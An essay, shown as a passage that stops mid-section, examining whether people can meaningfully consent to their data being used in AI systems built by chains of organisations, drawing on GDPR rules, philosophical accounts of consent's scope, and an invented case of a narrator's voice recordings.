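# Whether people can meaningfully consent when an AI system is built and run by many organisations

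## What consent does and what conditions it has to meet

A person who consents permits something that would otherwise wrong them or break the law. A patient consents to an operation, a homeowner to a visitor, a website's user to the tracking of their clicks. In ethics and in data protection law, the person who consents normally knows what the permission is for, who receives it and how long it lasts, and can withdraw it. These conditions are hard to meet for AI systems, because one organisation collects recordings, photographs or text, another assembles them into a dataset, a third trains a model on it, and others adapt the model and build products with it, often without any contact with the people whose data was used. Some scholars hold that consent loses its meaning in such a chain. Others answer that people can validly agree to uses nobody has specified yet, that groups should decide in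 place of individuals, or that AI training should rest on legal grounds other than consent.

### A power over what others may do

The legal philosopher Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, describes an odd power: with a nod, people can remove barriers that stood in the way of others, creating and destroying other people's rights and obligations. Unlike a promise, which binds the person who makes it, consent gives a right to somebody else. *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005), a review of a book by the law professor Peter Westen, gives everyday examples: consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and "the commercial appropriation of name and likeness into biography". An AI company that builds a synthetic voice from someone's recordings is also using a likeness, and whether it does wrong depends a good deal on whether that person allowed it.

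An act of consent has the basic form "A permits B to do X". Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, shows that this permission is specific to the people and the act involved. A woman who lets B into her home has not let C in, and she has not let B kiss her. She keeps her right to decide who enters, except that B may now come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes nearly the same structure, but adds that A agrees to the act "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to be touched in general. The set of actions that someone permits is the scope of their consent. Philosophers dispute what determines that scope. Dougherty's (2021) book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, argues that it is evidence about how to interpret the person's behaviour.

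Manson also distinguishes this power from official permission. An official who grants building consent has to check the plans against criteria, whereas a private person can agree without applying any, on a whim or to impress her boss. Replacing individual consent with some other arrangement takes away part of that discretion, even if the arrangement has other benefits.

### Conditions on the person and conditions on the arrangement

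Saying yes does not always give permission. Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have worked out what must be true of the person for consent to be valid. The short version of these validity conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is now standard: capacity to decide, adequate information and a free choice. In Manson's example of a failure, someone signs a form giving B her prize motorbike because B has threatened to kill her. The form clearly identifies the motorbike and B, but signing it gives B no permission to take the motorbike. Westen would say that she gave factual consent, because she acquiesced, but not legal consent. Hurd would rather not call it consent at all, because it changes nobody's rights. On either account, a signed form or ticked box is only evidence that somebody acquiesced, and does not settle whether they gave permission.

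Other conditions are structural, meaning that they concern what a person is asked to agree to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, find that consent has the same features in medicine, research and data protection: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, limits in time and a real way to withdraw. A patient, for example, agrees to a particular operation by a particular team within a known period. Structural conditions can fail even for an alert, well-advised person under no pressure, if the purpose is indefinite or the recipient is "our partners, present and future".

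Many familiar complaints about online consent concern its validity, and they arise as easily with one company as with ten. Pressure on users is one example. Some companies, Meta most prominently, have offered European users a choice between accepting tracking and paying for the service. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave its opinion that in most cases this does not produce valid consent. The problem is the choice users face, so it would remain even if the company never shared the data. Similar problems arise outside data protection. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) trace power imbalances and poor information through employment, plea bargaining, sexual relations and several other areas of US law. They point out that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing although its quality varies by degrees, so judges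 and lawmakers repeatedly have to decide how good consent must be to count.

Unread notices are harder to judge. Hurd discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that she was about to be injected. In Hurd's view, the doctor violated her rights, and his reasonable mistake only excuses him. By the same reasoning, a company that mistakes an uncomprehending click for agreement has at most an excuse. But according to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a doctor is to blame if a patient gets a fair and simple explanation and neglects to follow it, and in many areas of life the opportunity to choose well seems to be what matters. This defence would help a company that explained itself in two plain sentences, but it probably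 helps few companies, because a long privacy notice in legal language is hardly a fair and simple explanation.

The validity of consent and the structure of the system overlap in one area, the information a person is given. If a company knows which firms will receive her data but hides this in the notice, her consent is not valid, and a better notice would fix the problem. But a better notice can't help if nobody has chosen those firms yet, because the missing information doesn't exist and the problem comes from how the system is organised.

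### The basic rules in EU law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets both validity and structural conditions for consent. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. "Freely given" and "informed" are validity conditions. "Specific" is a structural condition, which Article 6(1)(a) applies to the purposes of the data processing.

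Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor, under Article 4(8), handles the data on a controller's behalf. For consent to be informed, the person should know at least who the controller is and what the purposes are, according to Recital 42 of the regulation's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. The same recital excludes consent from people who have no genuine choice, or who cannot refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from someone must tell them its identity, purposes and legal basis at the time of collection.

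Article 5 of the GDPR applies whatever the legal basis for processing. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes, though the rule is looser for research, statistics and public archives. Under Article 5(1)(e), they may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, though they may keep them longer for research. This limits how long organisations can keep identifiable data, but the GDPR sets no fixed expiry date for consent.

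Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Processing that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful. Article 7(1) requires the controller to be able to show that the person consented, which may be the hardest rule to meet for a company that obtained its data third-hand.

EU law has never made consent the only ground for using personal data; Pistilli and Trevelin say it has had several since at least 1995. Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists consent and five others, which cover use that is necessary for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Those legitimate interests must be weighed against the interests of the person whose data is used. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would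 expressly allow organisations to rely on this last ground to develop and operate AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the text is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. If consent fails in AI, training could therefore still be lawful on another ground, but it might still wrong the people whose data is used.

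### The AI chain and a narrator's ten hours of speech

The AI chain is the sequence of organisations that collect data, assemble datasets, train a model, adapt it and put it to use. Here, the "developer" is the organisation that trains the model, and the "deployer" is the one that puts it to use in a product or service. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts the model, and calls the firm that puts it to work the "user". The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and uses "deployer" for roughly what Reed and colleagues call a user. None of these labels determines who is a controller. A developer that decides for itself to train on a set of recordings decides why and how to process them, which makes it a controller for the training. A cloud company that runs the training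 on the developer's instructions is a processor.

Knowledge about the system is spread across the organisations, as the work is, and none of them has all of it. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limitations of their models but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, though they customise them for the settings where harm occurs. The firms that use the adapted models understand their own use best but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier. Reed and colleagues are asking who should answer for harm, but these gaps are also a problem for consent, because whoever asks for permission has to describe what will happen to the data.

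In an invented case, a narrator records ten hours of speech for a voice company. The voice company licenses the recordings to a dataset firm, which combines them with many other voices. A developer licenses the dataset and trains a speech model on it. Another firm adapts the model to produce calm reading voices, and an app company builds it into a product that reads users' texts aloud. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar case, in which a voice actor agrees to narrate audiobooks and an imitation of their voice could later be used to make political endorsements. In the invented case, the five organisations know the following.

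| Organisation | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Voice company | The narrator's name, the contract she signed, the dataset firm | Which developers license the dataset |
| Dataset firm | The voice company, its licence terms, the developers who are its customers | The narrator's name (it has a speaker number), what the voice company told her |
| Developer | The dataset firm, its description of the data, the firms that license the model | Who the speakers are, which products will use the model |
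| Adapting firm | The developer, the app company, the style of voice the app company wants | Which recordings went into the model |
| App company | The adapting firm, its own users, the texts the voice reads out | Who trained the model and on whose speech |

The narrator knows only the voice company, which is also the only company that has her name and could write to her. But only the app company knows what the voice is reading out, which is what she would most want to hear about. A message can get from one company to the other only if three firms in between pass it on.

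The recordings go no further than the developer, which passes on a model, so a rule about who may hold the recordings would not apply to the last two firms. The GDPR still applies to the dataset firm despite the use of a speaker number. Under Article 4(1), personal data include any information relating to a person whom someone can identify indirectly, for instance by an identification number, and the voice company can still match the number to the name.

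### Impossible in principle or unmet in practice

Suppose that the narrator's contract covers "speech technology purposes", lets the voice company share the recordings with unnamed partners, never expires and has no procedure for withdrawal. She is competent, she read every line, and she could easily have turned the work down. Her consent meets the conditions for validity, as far as so vague a contract allows, but it meets none of the structural conditions. It is fair to conclude that she did not meaningfully consent to the app. Her case does not show that nobody can meaningfully consent to anything at the far end of an AI chain.

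A condition is unmet in practice when existing arrangements don't satisfy it but another could, and impossible to meet in principle when no arrangement could, however well designed. Pistilli and Trevelin argue for something close to impossibility in principle, since they describe the mismatch between consent and AI as conceptual and not merely practical. The narrator's contract cannot establish this, because it is only one of the contracts she might have signed. To show that all the others would fail too, a critic needs a reason that applies to every one of them.

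Considering a different contract shows which of these failures are unavoidable. Suppose the new contract names the dataset firm and the developer, permits only the reading aloud of books, ends after three years, and requires each firm to bind the next to the same terms and pass on any withdrawal. Listing the partners fixes the earlier failure to name them. Withdrawal is harder to fix. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that once a model has learned from someone's data, that person cannot meaningfully withdraw without a complete retraining of the model, and that some effects may linger even then. Since a developer can retrain a model, though at great expense, an argument that meaningful withdrawal is impossible would have to rest on the lingering effects rather than the expense.

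Finding more bad contracts would not show that consent is impossible either. If ten thousand speech contracts were all as vague as this one, the most likely explanation would be that companies like wide permissions and narrators have little power to refuse them. Failures are stronger evidence of impossibility when people have tried hard to get consent right and had good reason to succeed. Cases where a company scraped people's photographs or posts from the web without telling them are weaker evidence than the vague contracts. Nobody asked those people for consent, so their cases cannot show that asking must fail. A single arrangement that worked would refute the claim of impossibility for the condition it met, but it would not help the narrator with the vague contract.

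Some cases are hard to classify because consent is possible but ruinously expensive. Levinson and Pozen distinguish meaningful consent from feasible consent, which depends on whether the parties can find each other and reach agreement at a bearable cost. Consent is highly feasible when a developer needs a signed contract from only one narrator. A developer who wanted the same from everyone whose speech or writing appears in a dataset gathered from across the web might have to give up most of the dataset. The conditions for consent are then unmet in practice, possibly permanently, but they could still be met by using a smaller dataset with proper permissions. Calling consent impossible assumes that developers must go on building systems of the present size, and that assumption needs its own defence.

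## The view that consent loses its meaning in AI

Pistilli and Trevelin argue most fully that even a carefully drafted contract would fail. They accept that a person can consent to the first use of her data, such as training a model, but argue that she cannot meaningfully consent to the many things the model may later produce, or to how far others use and spread them. They call this the "consent gap" and trace it to the scope of the permission, its duration and its effect on the person's later freedom.

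### Scope, duration and later freedom

The scope problem is clearest when people have never heard of a use, because they can't consent to it. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them, and used the photographs to build a facial recognition tool for law enforcement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of what people say online about harms from AI, includes a comment from a user who had only just found out that an AI company had trained its models on two years of posts on a platform.

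Pistilli and Trevelin argue that someone who gives voice samples for one application can't anticipate everything a model might make that voice say. In their example, a model that copies a voice actor's audiobook narration could also deliver hate speech or financial advice. Further training weakens the link between the original permission and what the model produces, an effect they call "representational drift". Data can also reveal more than people expect. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant, and one father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after she began to receive advertisements for baby products.

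A blog post that previewed the chapter, *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), applies this to the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, informed and unambiguous, which it calls "almost impossible to fulfill" for generative AI. The chapter argues that consent can't be specific because developers can't predict what their models will do with the data, can't be informed because most people couldn't follow a technical description of the model, and can't be unambiguous because no form could list all the possible outputs.

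The temporality problem is that permission to train a model has no natural end. One person's influence is difficult to remove from a trained model, and Pistilli and Trevelin add that developers keep changing their models after training. A company that deploys a model often has no access to the original dataset, so it can't find the people in it and ask them again. Users also post the model's outputs online, where other developers may collect them as training data. Each round takes the current use further from the original permission, a process Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent decay". Ordinary consent is narrower, since joining one study doesn't enrol anyone in later ones.

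People normally use consent to decide for themselves who may do what to them. In the autonomy trap, according to Pistilli and Trevelin, consenting to AI training can reduce people's ability to decide things later. A profile built from someone's data affects how other people see them. A lending model trained on people's financial histories may later classify them as high-risk, which can lead to them being refused credit or housing. A synthetic copy of a person may speak in ways that person would reject.

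### Who answers for the limits

Whoever receives consent is normally responsible for staying within its limits. Pistilli and Trevelin say that in AI this responsibility becomes diffuse, for causal, institutional and temporal reasons. If a synthetic voice trained on thousands of recordings produces harmful speech that sounds like one particular speaker, it's hard to show that her recordings caused it. If a social media platform obtains the consent and sells the data to a developer, which licenses its model to a third company, each can treat the limits of the consent as somebody else's concern. As the system changes over the years, the people who modify it are no longer those who made the original promises. Pistilli and Trevelin ask whether every organisation should then obtain consent for its own stage, but leave the question open.

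Of these difficulties, only the institutional one depends on there being more than one organisation. A single developer would have just as much trouble tracing an output to a recording, and a single company can change its staff and its plans. The problems of scope and duration would also largely remain if the narrator's voice company had trained the model and built the reading app itself, because it still couldn't have predicted every sentence and the model would still retain something of her speech. Much of the case, then, is about general-purpose models, however many firms build them. A chain of firms makes matters worse because the firm that has to keep the promise is no longer the one that made it.

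Pistilli and Trevelin illustrate the confusion with voice assistants. Users agreed to let a company record them to improve the service, and learned years later that human contractors were listening, sometimes to intimate conversations the device had recorded by accident. Using contractors did make it less clear who was accountable. But the company knew it had hired them and could have told its users, so the example is weak evidence that such confusion is unavoidable.

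Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021), in *AI, big data, and the future of consent*, make broader complaints about the large-scale analysis of personal data in general. The first is a lack of transparency. Companies guard their methods, some models are too complex for their own makers to explain, and almost nobody reads privacy policies. They cite a 2008 estimate that an average internet user would need 76 working days to read a year's worth of these policies. One secretive company with a long policy is enough to cause this problem, though each additional company adds another policy to read.

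They also worry about repurposed data. Someone may be content for her friends to see what she likes on Facebook but object strongly when a third party uses those likes to predict her sexual orientation or her politics. Reporters at the New York Times obtained a file of more than 50 billion location records from over 12 million American phones; many of the owners had probably thought they were letting an app find the local weather. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which developers train general-purpose models on brain recordings that researchers collected decades ago under strict rules, combined with data from commercial devices. Selling or passing on data takes at least two organisations, and the second usually has no contact with the person. But a single organisation can also repurpose data, as when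 a hospital searches its own records for unknown patterns. The hospital can't say in advance what it will find because, as *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* points out, the aim of such research is to find something unexpected.

Pistilli and Trevelin's remaining complaint is that people who dislike the terms have no meaningful alternative except to go without the service. A long chain of organisations matters least to this complaint, because the worst case is a single dominant company. They cite the German competition authority's 2019 finding that Facebook had abused its market position by making users accept data collection from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. More companies competing for the same users would probably help.

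### The argument in numbered steps

The case for incoherence is easier to judge as a chain of premises, beginning with the structural conditions that consent has to meet elsewhere.

1. Consent to a use of data is meaningful only if it meets every structural condition, from a specific purpose to a real way to withdraw. This is a claim about what consent is, so it covers every possible arrangement.
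2. Nobody can foresee everything a generative model will produce or everything people will do with it, so nobody can state a specific purpose and scope when asking for consent. This asserts impossibility in principle.
3. Several organisations share the work and none of them sees all of it, so the person can't identify who is responsible for keeping to the limits. This describes a failure in practice, since contracts could name the firms and say which of them answers for what.
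4. A trained model keeps traces of the data and its outputs spread, so the permission never ends and the person can't take it back. This is a mixture. The cost of retraining is a practical obstacle, but traces that survived retraining, or copies that nobody could recall, would defeat any arrangement.
5. Therefore nobody can meaningfully consent to the use of their data in AI. This asserts impossibility in principle.

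The autonomy trap is irrelevant to this argument because it concerns the effects of consent, not its structure. Unreadable policies and missing alternatives are also irrelevant because they make consent invalid but don't make its object indefinite. If every condition is necessary, the failure of any one is enough for consent to lose its meaning, but the argument requires that condition to fail for every AI system.

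The premise about what consent is looks too strict as it stands. A patient can withdraw her consent to having her appendix removed until the surgeon operates. She can't undo the operation afterwards, but her consent was still meaningful. A right to withdraw can cover only what others can still stop. With a trained model, that may be quite a lot, depending partly on how well machine unlearning techniques can remove the influence of particular data.

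The premise about foresight confuses predicting what will happen with saying what is allowed. A contract that allows only the reading aloud of books covers millions of sentences the narrator will never hear, but it still excludes every political endorsement. Pistilli and Trevelin's own example depends on this distinction. They describe hate speech and financial advice as entirely outside what the voice actor agreed to, which they can only do because the agreement had a definite scope. A company that generates such speech has broken the agreement, but that doesn't make the agreement meaningless.

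People may be able to consent meaningfully to the use of their data in an AI system even if its model is hard to explain. Andreotta and colleagues observe that a patient can consent to heart surgery without knowing how the heart works, as long as she knows the risks and what her life will be like afterwards. They think people need to know how others are using their data, but don't need to understand the algorithm fully. An audiobook narrator could understand "a computer will read novels in a voice partly based on yours" without having heard of neural networks.

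Pistilli and Trevelin could reasonably reply that a surgeon with permission for one operation can't accidentally perform a thousand others, but a model that can read novels in someone's voice can also read anything else in it. The limits on its use are only written terms, and whoever holds the model has the full capability. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI largely agree. They regard consent at the training stage as a yes-or-no choice that gives people no direct control over how, where or for how long others use the model.

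They reach a different conclusion, though, and propose checking permission each time somebody asks the model for something. One piece of software would work out which artists and works a request refers to, and another would look up those artists' conditions in a registry. Anyone not in the registry would count as having refused, and those in it could change their conditions, set a time limit or withdraw. In their worked example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system refuses because Grimes allows the use of her voice with a user's original material but not with somebody else's song.

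This is a design, not a working system, and Hutiri and colleagues admit that nobody has established how accurately the checks would work or who should run the registry. It also works only when a request names someone. A request for a "calm reading voice" names nobody, so the registry would protect Grimes but not a narrator whose ten hours of recordings were mixed with many other voices. Still, the design shows that a limit on use need not be tied to the moment of training, a possibility missing from the premise about foresight.

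### Apple's permissions and a weaker conclusion

Pistilli and Trevelin describe what they call a strong example of consent done right, whereas if the argument were sound, there would be no good examples of consent in AI. Apple's HealthKit and ResearchKit, which let apps and researchers use health data from people's devices, ask for explicit permission before collecting or sharing anything. According to Pistilli and Trevelin, users can decide which data to share, with whom and for what purpose, and can still receive personalised health recommendations from AI.

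The chapter keeps the notion of consent but says it "needs to evolve". It takes up a suggestion by the ethicist Catherine Flick, who follows the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill in treating informed consent as a waiver of normative expectations. On this account, a person who consents sets aside a particular expectation about how others will treat her. The narrator might waive her expectation that nobody will copy her voice for audiobooks and keep all her other expectations. She could do that without picturing every output, which makes the scope problem much less serious.

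Pistilli is more explicit in a July 2025 blog post about her chapter with Trevelin. Rather than "throwing up our hands and declaring consent impossible", she lists what a system with meaningful consent would need: permissions that people revisit when a system gains new abilities, detailed control over how others may transform and combine their data, software that monitors its use, and a say for communities. The list shows that she considers meaningful consent a coherent idea. It fits the well-supported conclusion that a single click when data is collected can't authorise everything a generative system might do.

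Pistilli and Trevelin could reply that Apple's arrangement works only because the chain is short and the uses are limited. The user deals with one company's interface, sees which app wants the data, and chooses among separate items such as heart rate and sleep. None of this holds for a model trained on the speech of thousands of people and sold for any purpose. The reply is fair and could go further, because a permission screen controls only whether the app receives the data. What happens to it afterwards depends on the developer's promises and the law.

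Encrypted messaging offers some support for the reply. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) argue that using such messages to train a shared model is always incompatible with encryption. They say an AI assistant that processes the messages may be acceptable if it runs on the user's device where possible, lets no third party see the content, and uses it only to fulfil that user's requests. It should also stay off until the user opts in. They acknowledge that meaningful consent is not simple even then, partly because a conversation has more than one participant, but they treat it as achievable.

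However, anyone who gives this reply concedes the main point, because if consent works when the chain is short and the uses are limited, then AI itself doesn't make it meaningless. Long chains and unlimited uses do, and companies choose those. A narrower argument survives. When a developer wants data for a general-purpose model and will accept no limits on how customers use the model, nobody can describe a specific purpose because there isn't one. Defenders of broad consent, meaning one agreement to a range of future uses under oversight, would say that a person can still permit this. Medical writers disagree about whether broad consent is good enough. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* states that patients can give valid consent through broad and other newer models, while *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* finds that none of them fully resolves the tension between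 disclosure and feasibility.

Companies that want to reuse data for a new purpose also have possible, if inconvenient, remedies that a critic of consent can't easily dismiss. India's data protection law has no general ground for processing data like the EU's "legitimate interests". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company there that wants to train on data its customers' original consent didn't cover can ask for consent again, anonymise the data or leave it out of training.

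Andreotta and colleagues take the same view of their own list. They say medical research has already dealt with repurposing and missing alternatives through dynamic consent, which lets participants accept or refuse new uses as they come up. For commercial data, they propose review by ethics committees, modelled on the 200 or more that review research on people in Australia, and contracts in the form of comics. They admit that they haven't tested any of this and that Google or Facebook would be hard to persuade, so they would start with universities. Part of the plan replaces consent instead of repairing it, since Australian committees can release data for new medical research without asking participants again if asking is impractical and the risk is minimal. In his later book, *Rethinking Informed Consent in the Big Data Age*, Andreotta argues that small changes to how companies ask for consent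 online could let people manage their own privacy.

Hartzog's *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018) barely mentions AI, but it may be the best support for the critics' view. Hartzog argues that people can't control their data through online services even if every company behaves well. Companies have to design the menus from which people choose, and the design steers the choice. People would also face more decisions than they could make, even if every company had a perfect consent screen. A mobile app can ask for more than 200 permissions, and although the average is about five, people use many apps and have limited time. Hartzog therefore wants lawmakers to ban some practices and impose duties of loyalty on companies.

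This is close to an impossibility in principle, but it applies to the total number of decisions, not to each one. Someone who received two requests a year could think hard about both. The narrator has one contract to read, so Hartzog's argument gives no reason to think she can't consent. It does give a strong reason not to rely on consent for everyone who has ever posted a comment.

Software might take over some of the decisions. Pistilli's post raises the possibility of "algorithmic guardians" that monitor where a person's data goes. *Beyond Lessig's Code for Internet Privacy* (Schwartz, 2000) discusses an earlier version of the idea, the "electronic butler" that the law professor Lawrence Lessig proposed in 1999. The butler would be part of the web browser and would negotiate privacy terms with each site. Schwartz doubted that the market would produce good terms for it to accept, and experience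 with cookie banners since then has not proved him wrong.

Some evidence suggests that better information would help. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) tested whether people who say they value privacy and then give their data away are yielding to temptation or responding sensibly to uncertainty about the risks. The results favoured the second explanation, and Cofone recommends rules that make risks clearer and allow for changing circumstances. Such rules would improve consent only as far as somebody knows the risks, and a developer can't say what customers will do with its model.

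### What AI adds to the autonomy trap

Agreeing to something usually limits what a person can do later. A narrator who signs an exclusive contract can't work for a rival, a borrower has to keep up the repayments, and a patient who agrees to an amputation can't get the limb back. These agreements are still meaningful, and people could hardly plan their lives without being able to make binding agreements. If consent to AI training is a trap, losing later options can't be the only reason.

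The feedback loop in which profiles shape people's choices is older than generative AI. Schwartz quotes Lessig's description of commercial profiling, in which "the pattern is then fed back to you in the form of options". A year earlier, Schwartz had argued in *Privacy and Democracy in Cyberspace* that nobody could know what would happen to the data they generated online, and that this deterred people from the thinking aloud and discussion on which their choices depend. Both worries arise even when a single website profiles its own visitors.

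The lending example has a different weakness. A lending model learns from so many borrowers' records that if one of them had kept her history out of the training data, the model would have been almost identical and would have given her the same score when she applied for a loan. Similarly, Target could recognise one pregnant teenager's purchases because it had learned from other shoppers, so refusing to let the company train on her records would have protected her very little. Individual consent makes almost no difference in these cases. That is a serious objection to relying on it, but consent would have to make a large difference to be a trap.

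AI adds most to the problem of consent through synthetic copies. An exclusive contract restricts what a narrator may do, whereas a model of her voice lets strangers produce speech that listeners attribute to her, without her taking part. The model can also compete with her for the work she lives on. Impersonators have always been able to do a little of this, but they could not cheaply produce speech of any length for anyone who asked. The narrator also has less warning of the consequences than a borrower, who knows the size of the repayments.

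How much freedom she loses still depends on the terms. She would lose some work by letting others imitate her in audiobooks for three years, but could lose most of her career and some of her reputation by letting them do it for any purpose, forever. Lawmakers can forbid the second bargain if it is too harmful, however clearly she agreed to it. *What makes personal data processing by social networking services permissible* takes a similar approach to social networks, arguing that whether the exchange of data for services is permissible should depend on how valuable the options are to users with differing abilities to make decisions and to third parties, rather than on users' autonomous consent. By that test, asking a narrator for an unlimited licence to her voice could be wrong even if she understood all its terms.

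## The view that people can validly agree to open-ended uses

Nobody who gives permission knows everything that will follow from it. Someone who lends a friend a camera, for example, doesn't know which pictures the friend will take. Manson concludes in *The Scope of Consent* that all consent is "broad", because it permits a type of action and any type contains more particular actions than anyone could list. Similarly, countless different sets of apples would satisfy a request for five red apples, but four apples or five green ones wouldn't. If Manson is right, a narrator who can't foresee what a speech model will say in her voice is in much the same position as the camera's owner, and critics need a reason beyond that lack of foresight to call her permission meaningless.

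A permission can have limits, though, even when no one is sure where they are. In another of Manson's examples, B asks whether he may kiss A, and she says yes. B then leaves the room and comes back to kiss her after a bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. The permission has surely lapsed after twenty years, but nothing A said settles whether it still held after the bike ride. Defenders of open-ended consent therefore have to explain what sets the limits.

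### What sets the limits of a permission

Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* compares three answers to the question of what a person has consented to: what she intended, what she successfully communicated, and what the evidence supports. Suppose the app company in the narrator's chain takes on a new customer, and her cloned voice reads a political advertisement. Her contract permits "speech technology purposes" and mentions neither advertising nor politics.

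If the narrator's intention decides the matter, she consented to the advertisement only if she meant to release the company from its duty not to do such a thing. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard says this answer is attractive because it gives people control over their own moral boundaries. The narrator permitted the advertisement if she meant to allow any use at all, but not if she had only books in mind. However, nobody else can see which she intended when she signed the contract.

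Manson adds that a person's intentions don't fully determine what her consent covers. A patient who lets a clinician take blood has probably never wondered where the syringe came from, so she can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish one, yet a clinician who uses one does her no wrong. The fact that she would have agreed to the syringe anyway can't fully explain this, because consent can stand even if the person would have refused had she known more. Manson imagines a woman who agrees to casual sex with a man who takes it as the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She did consent to the sex, even though she now wishes she hadn't.

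If consent depends on successful communication, the company must also have correctly understood her as permitting the advertisement. Under the vague contract it probably didn't, since nobody raised the subject. The app company's position is even stranger, because it has never dealt with her and knows her wishes only through a series of licences.

The philosopher Victor Tadros argues that a person who consents must try to communicate it but need not succeed. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) sets out Tadros's argument. Duties rule out options when people decide what to do, and someone who consents intends to make one of those options available again to another person. She can't intend to change that person's deliberation without trying to tell them. On Tadros's view, her consent is still valid if she gives it in an email that ends up in a spam folder.

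Renzo thinks even the attempt is unnecessary. In his example, a parent watches through a security camera as an estranged son takes money from the car, and silently consents so that the son won't be a thief. Renzo concludes that the son hasn't stolen the money, although he has behaved disrespectfully. But Renzo calls consent "defective" when the other person isn't responsive to it, and says this can leave that person with a duty to apologise or explain. If the narrator turned out not to mind the advertisement, the company might still owe her an explanation. Manson's *Permissive consent* argues that consent can't happen in the mind alone, because it has to change other people's reasons for acting.

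Dougherty prefers the answer based on evidence. Ichikawa (2022) quotes the principle in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An action falls within someone's consent if she has given consent and not revoked it, and if two bodies of evidence sufficiently support the reading that she meant it to cover that action: the reliable evidence already available to the other party, and the evidence that party would have after making the enquiries it ought to make. Custom, context and past dealings count as evidence, and the amount required depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

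The wide wording of the narrator's contract favours the company. But an apparent political endorsement could do her lasting harm, and the voice company has her address and could ask her. Unless somebody asks, the advertisement probably falls outside her consent.

The three answers differ when the contract is clear but the narrator misreads it. If it lists "political advertising" and she takes this to mean notices about polling stations, she never intended to permit a campaign advertisement. The accounts based on intention and communication therefore exclude the advertisement from her consent, but the account based on evidence may well include it. Woodard gives a milder example, in which a host says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, and the guest arrives with a Labrador. The invitation covers the Labrador because its public meaning matters more than what the host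 pictured.

Ichikawa objects that Dougherty confuses having consent with having checked for it. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor ought to make sure that the patient understood. But on Dougherty's principle, the doctor's research into how the patient speaks makes it true that he has consented, though the patient has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa would treat checking as a separate duty. On that view, if the narrator had permitted the advertisement, a company that ran it without asking her would have treated her carelessly, but it wouldn't have used her voice without consent. This seems the better description, and it still gives the company a reason to ask.

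Woodard's objection is more practical. People applying the principle have to weigh conventions, personal history and the cost of asking, and they will often disagree about what is reasonable. That is a serious drawback in a chain of five companies, four of which have never met the narrator. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, argues that people must be able to tell whether they have permission, because otherwise they would run too great a moral risk in dealing with each other. A contract that explicitly allows or forbids political uses would help the app company more than any theory of interpretation.

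### How much a person has to understand

Consent with clear limits may still be invalid if the person giving it understands too little. Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that valid consent requires little understanding. A person has to know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

They explain the last requirement with a patient called Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor take a muscle sample with "a needle". He imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much wider one. What he has permitted depends on what they both understood by the word. If he took it to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even though he would have refused if he had seen it. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, he has consented to nothing, because the doctor was proposing something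 else. The clinical context also narrows the meaning by excluding other kinds of needle, such as those used in gramophones.

By the same reasoning, if the voice company means any synthetic speech but the narrator thinks they are discussing audiobooks, she has permitted only audiobooks. If they both mean any synthetic speech, she may have permitted the political advertisement, even if it surprises her. The two sides would then argue about whether the advertisement is comparable to the gramophone needle.

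On this account she doesn't need to understand the risks or the purpose, just as people can lend their cars for an hour without asking why. Companies may still have to disclose these things, because Millum and Bromwich separate what a person must understand from what others must tell her. They compare two researchers testing a drug. Both tell a volunteer about risks A and B and warn that there may be others. The drug also carries risk C, which nobody has discovered in the first case but which the researcher hides in the second. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, but his consent is valid only in the first, because hiding the risk gives the second researcher illegitimate control over his decision.

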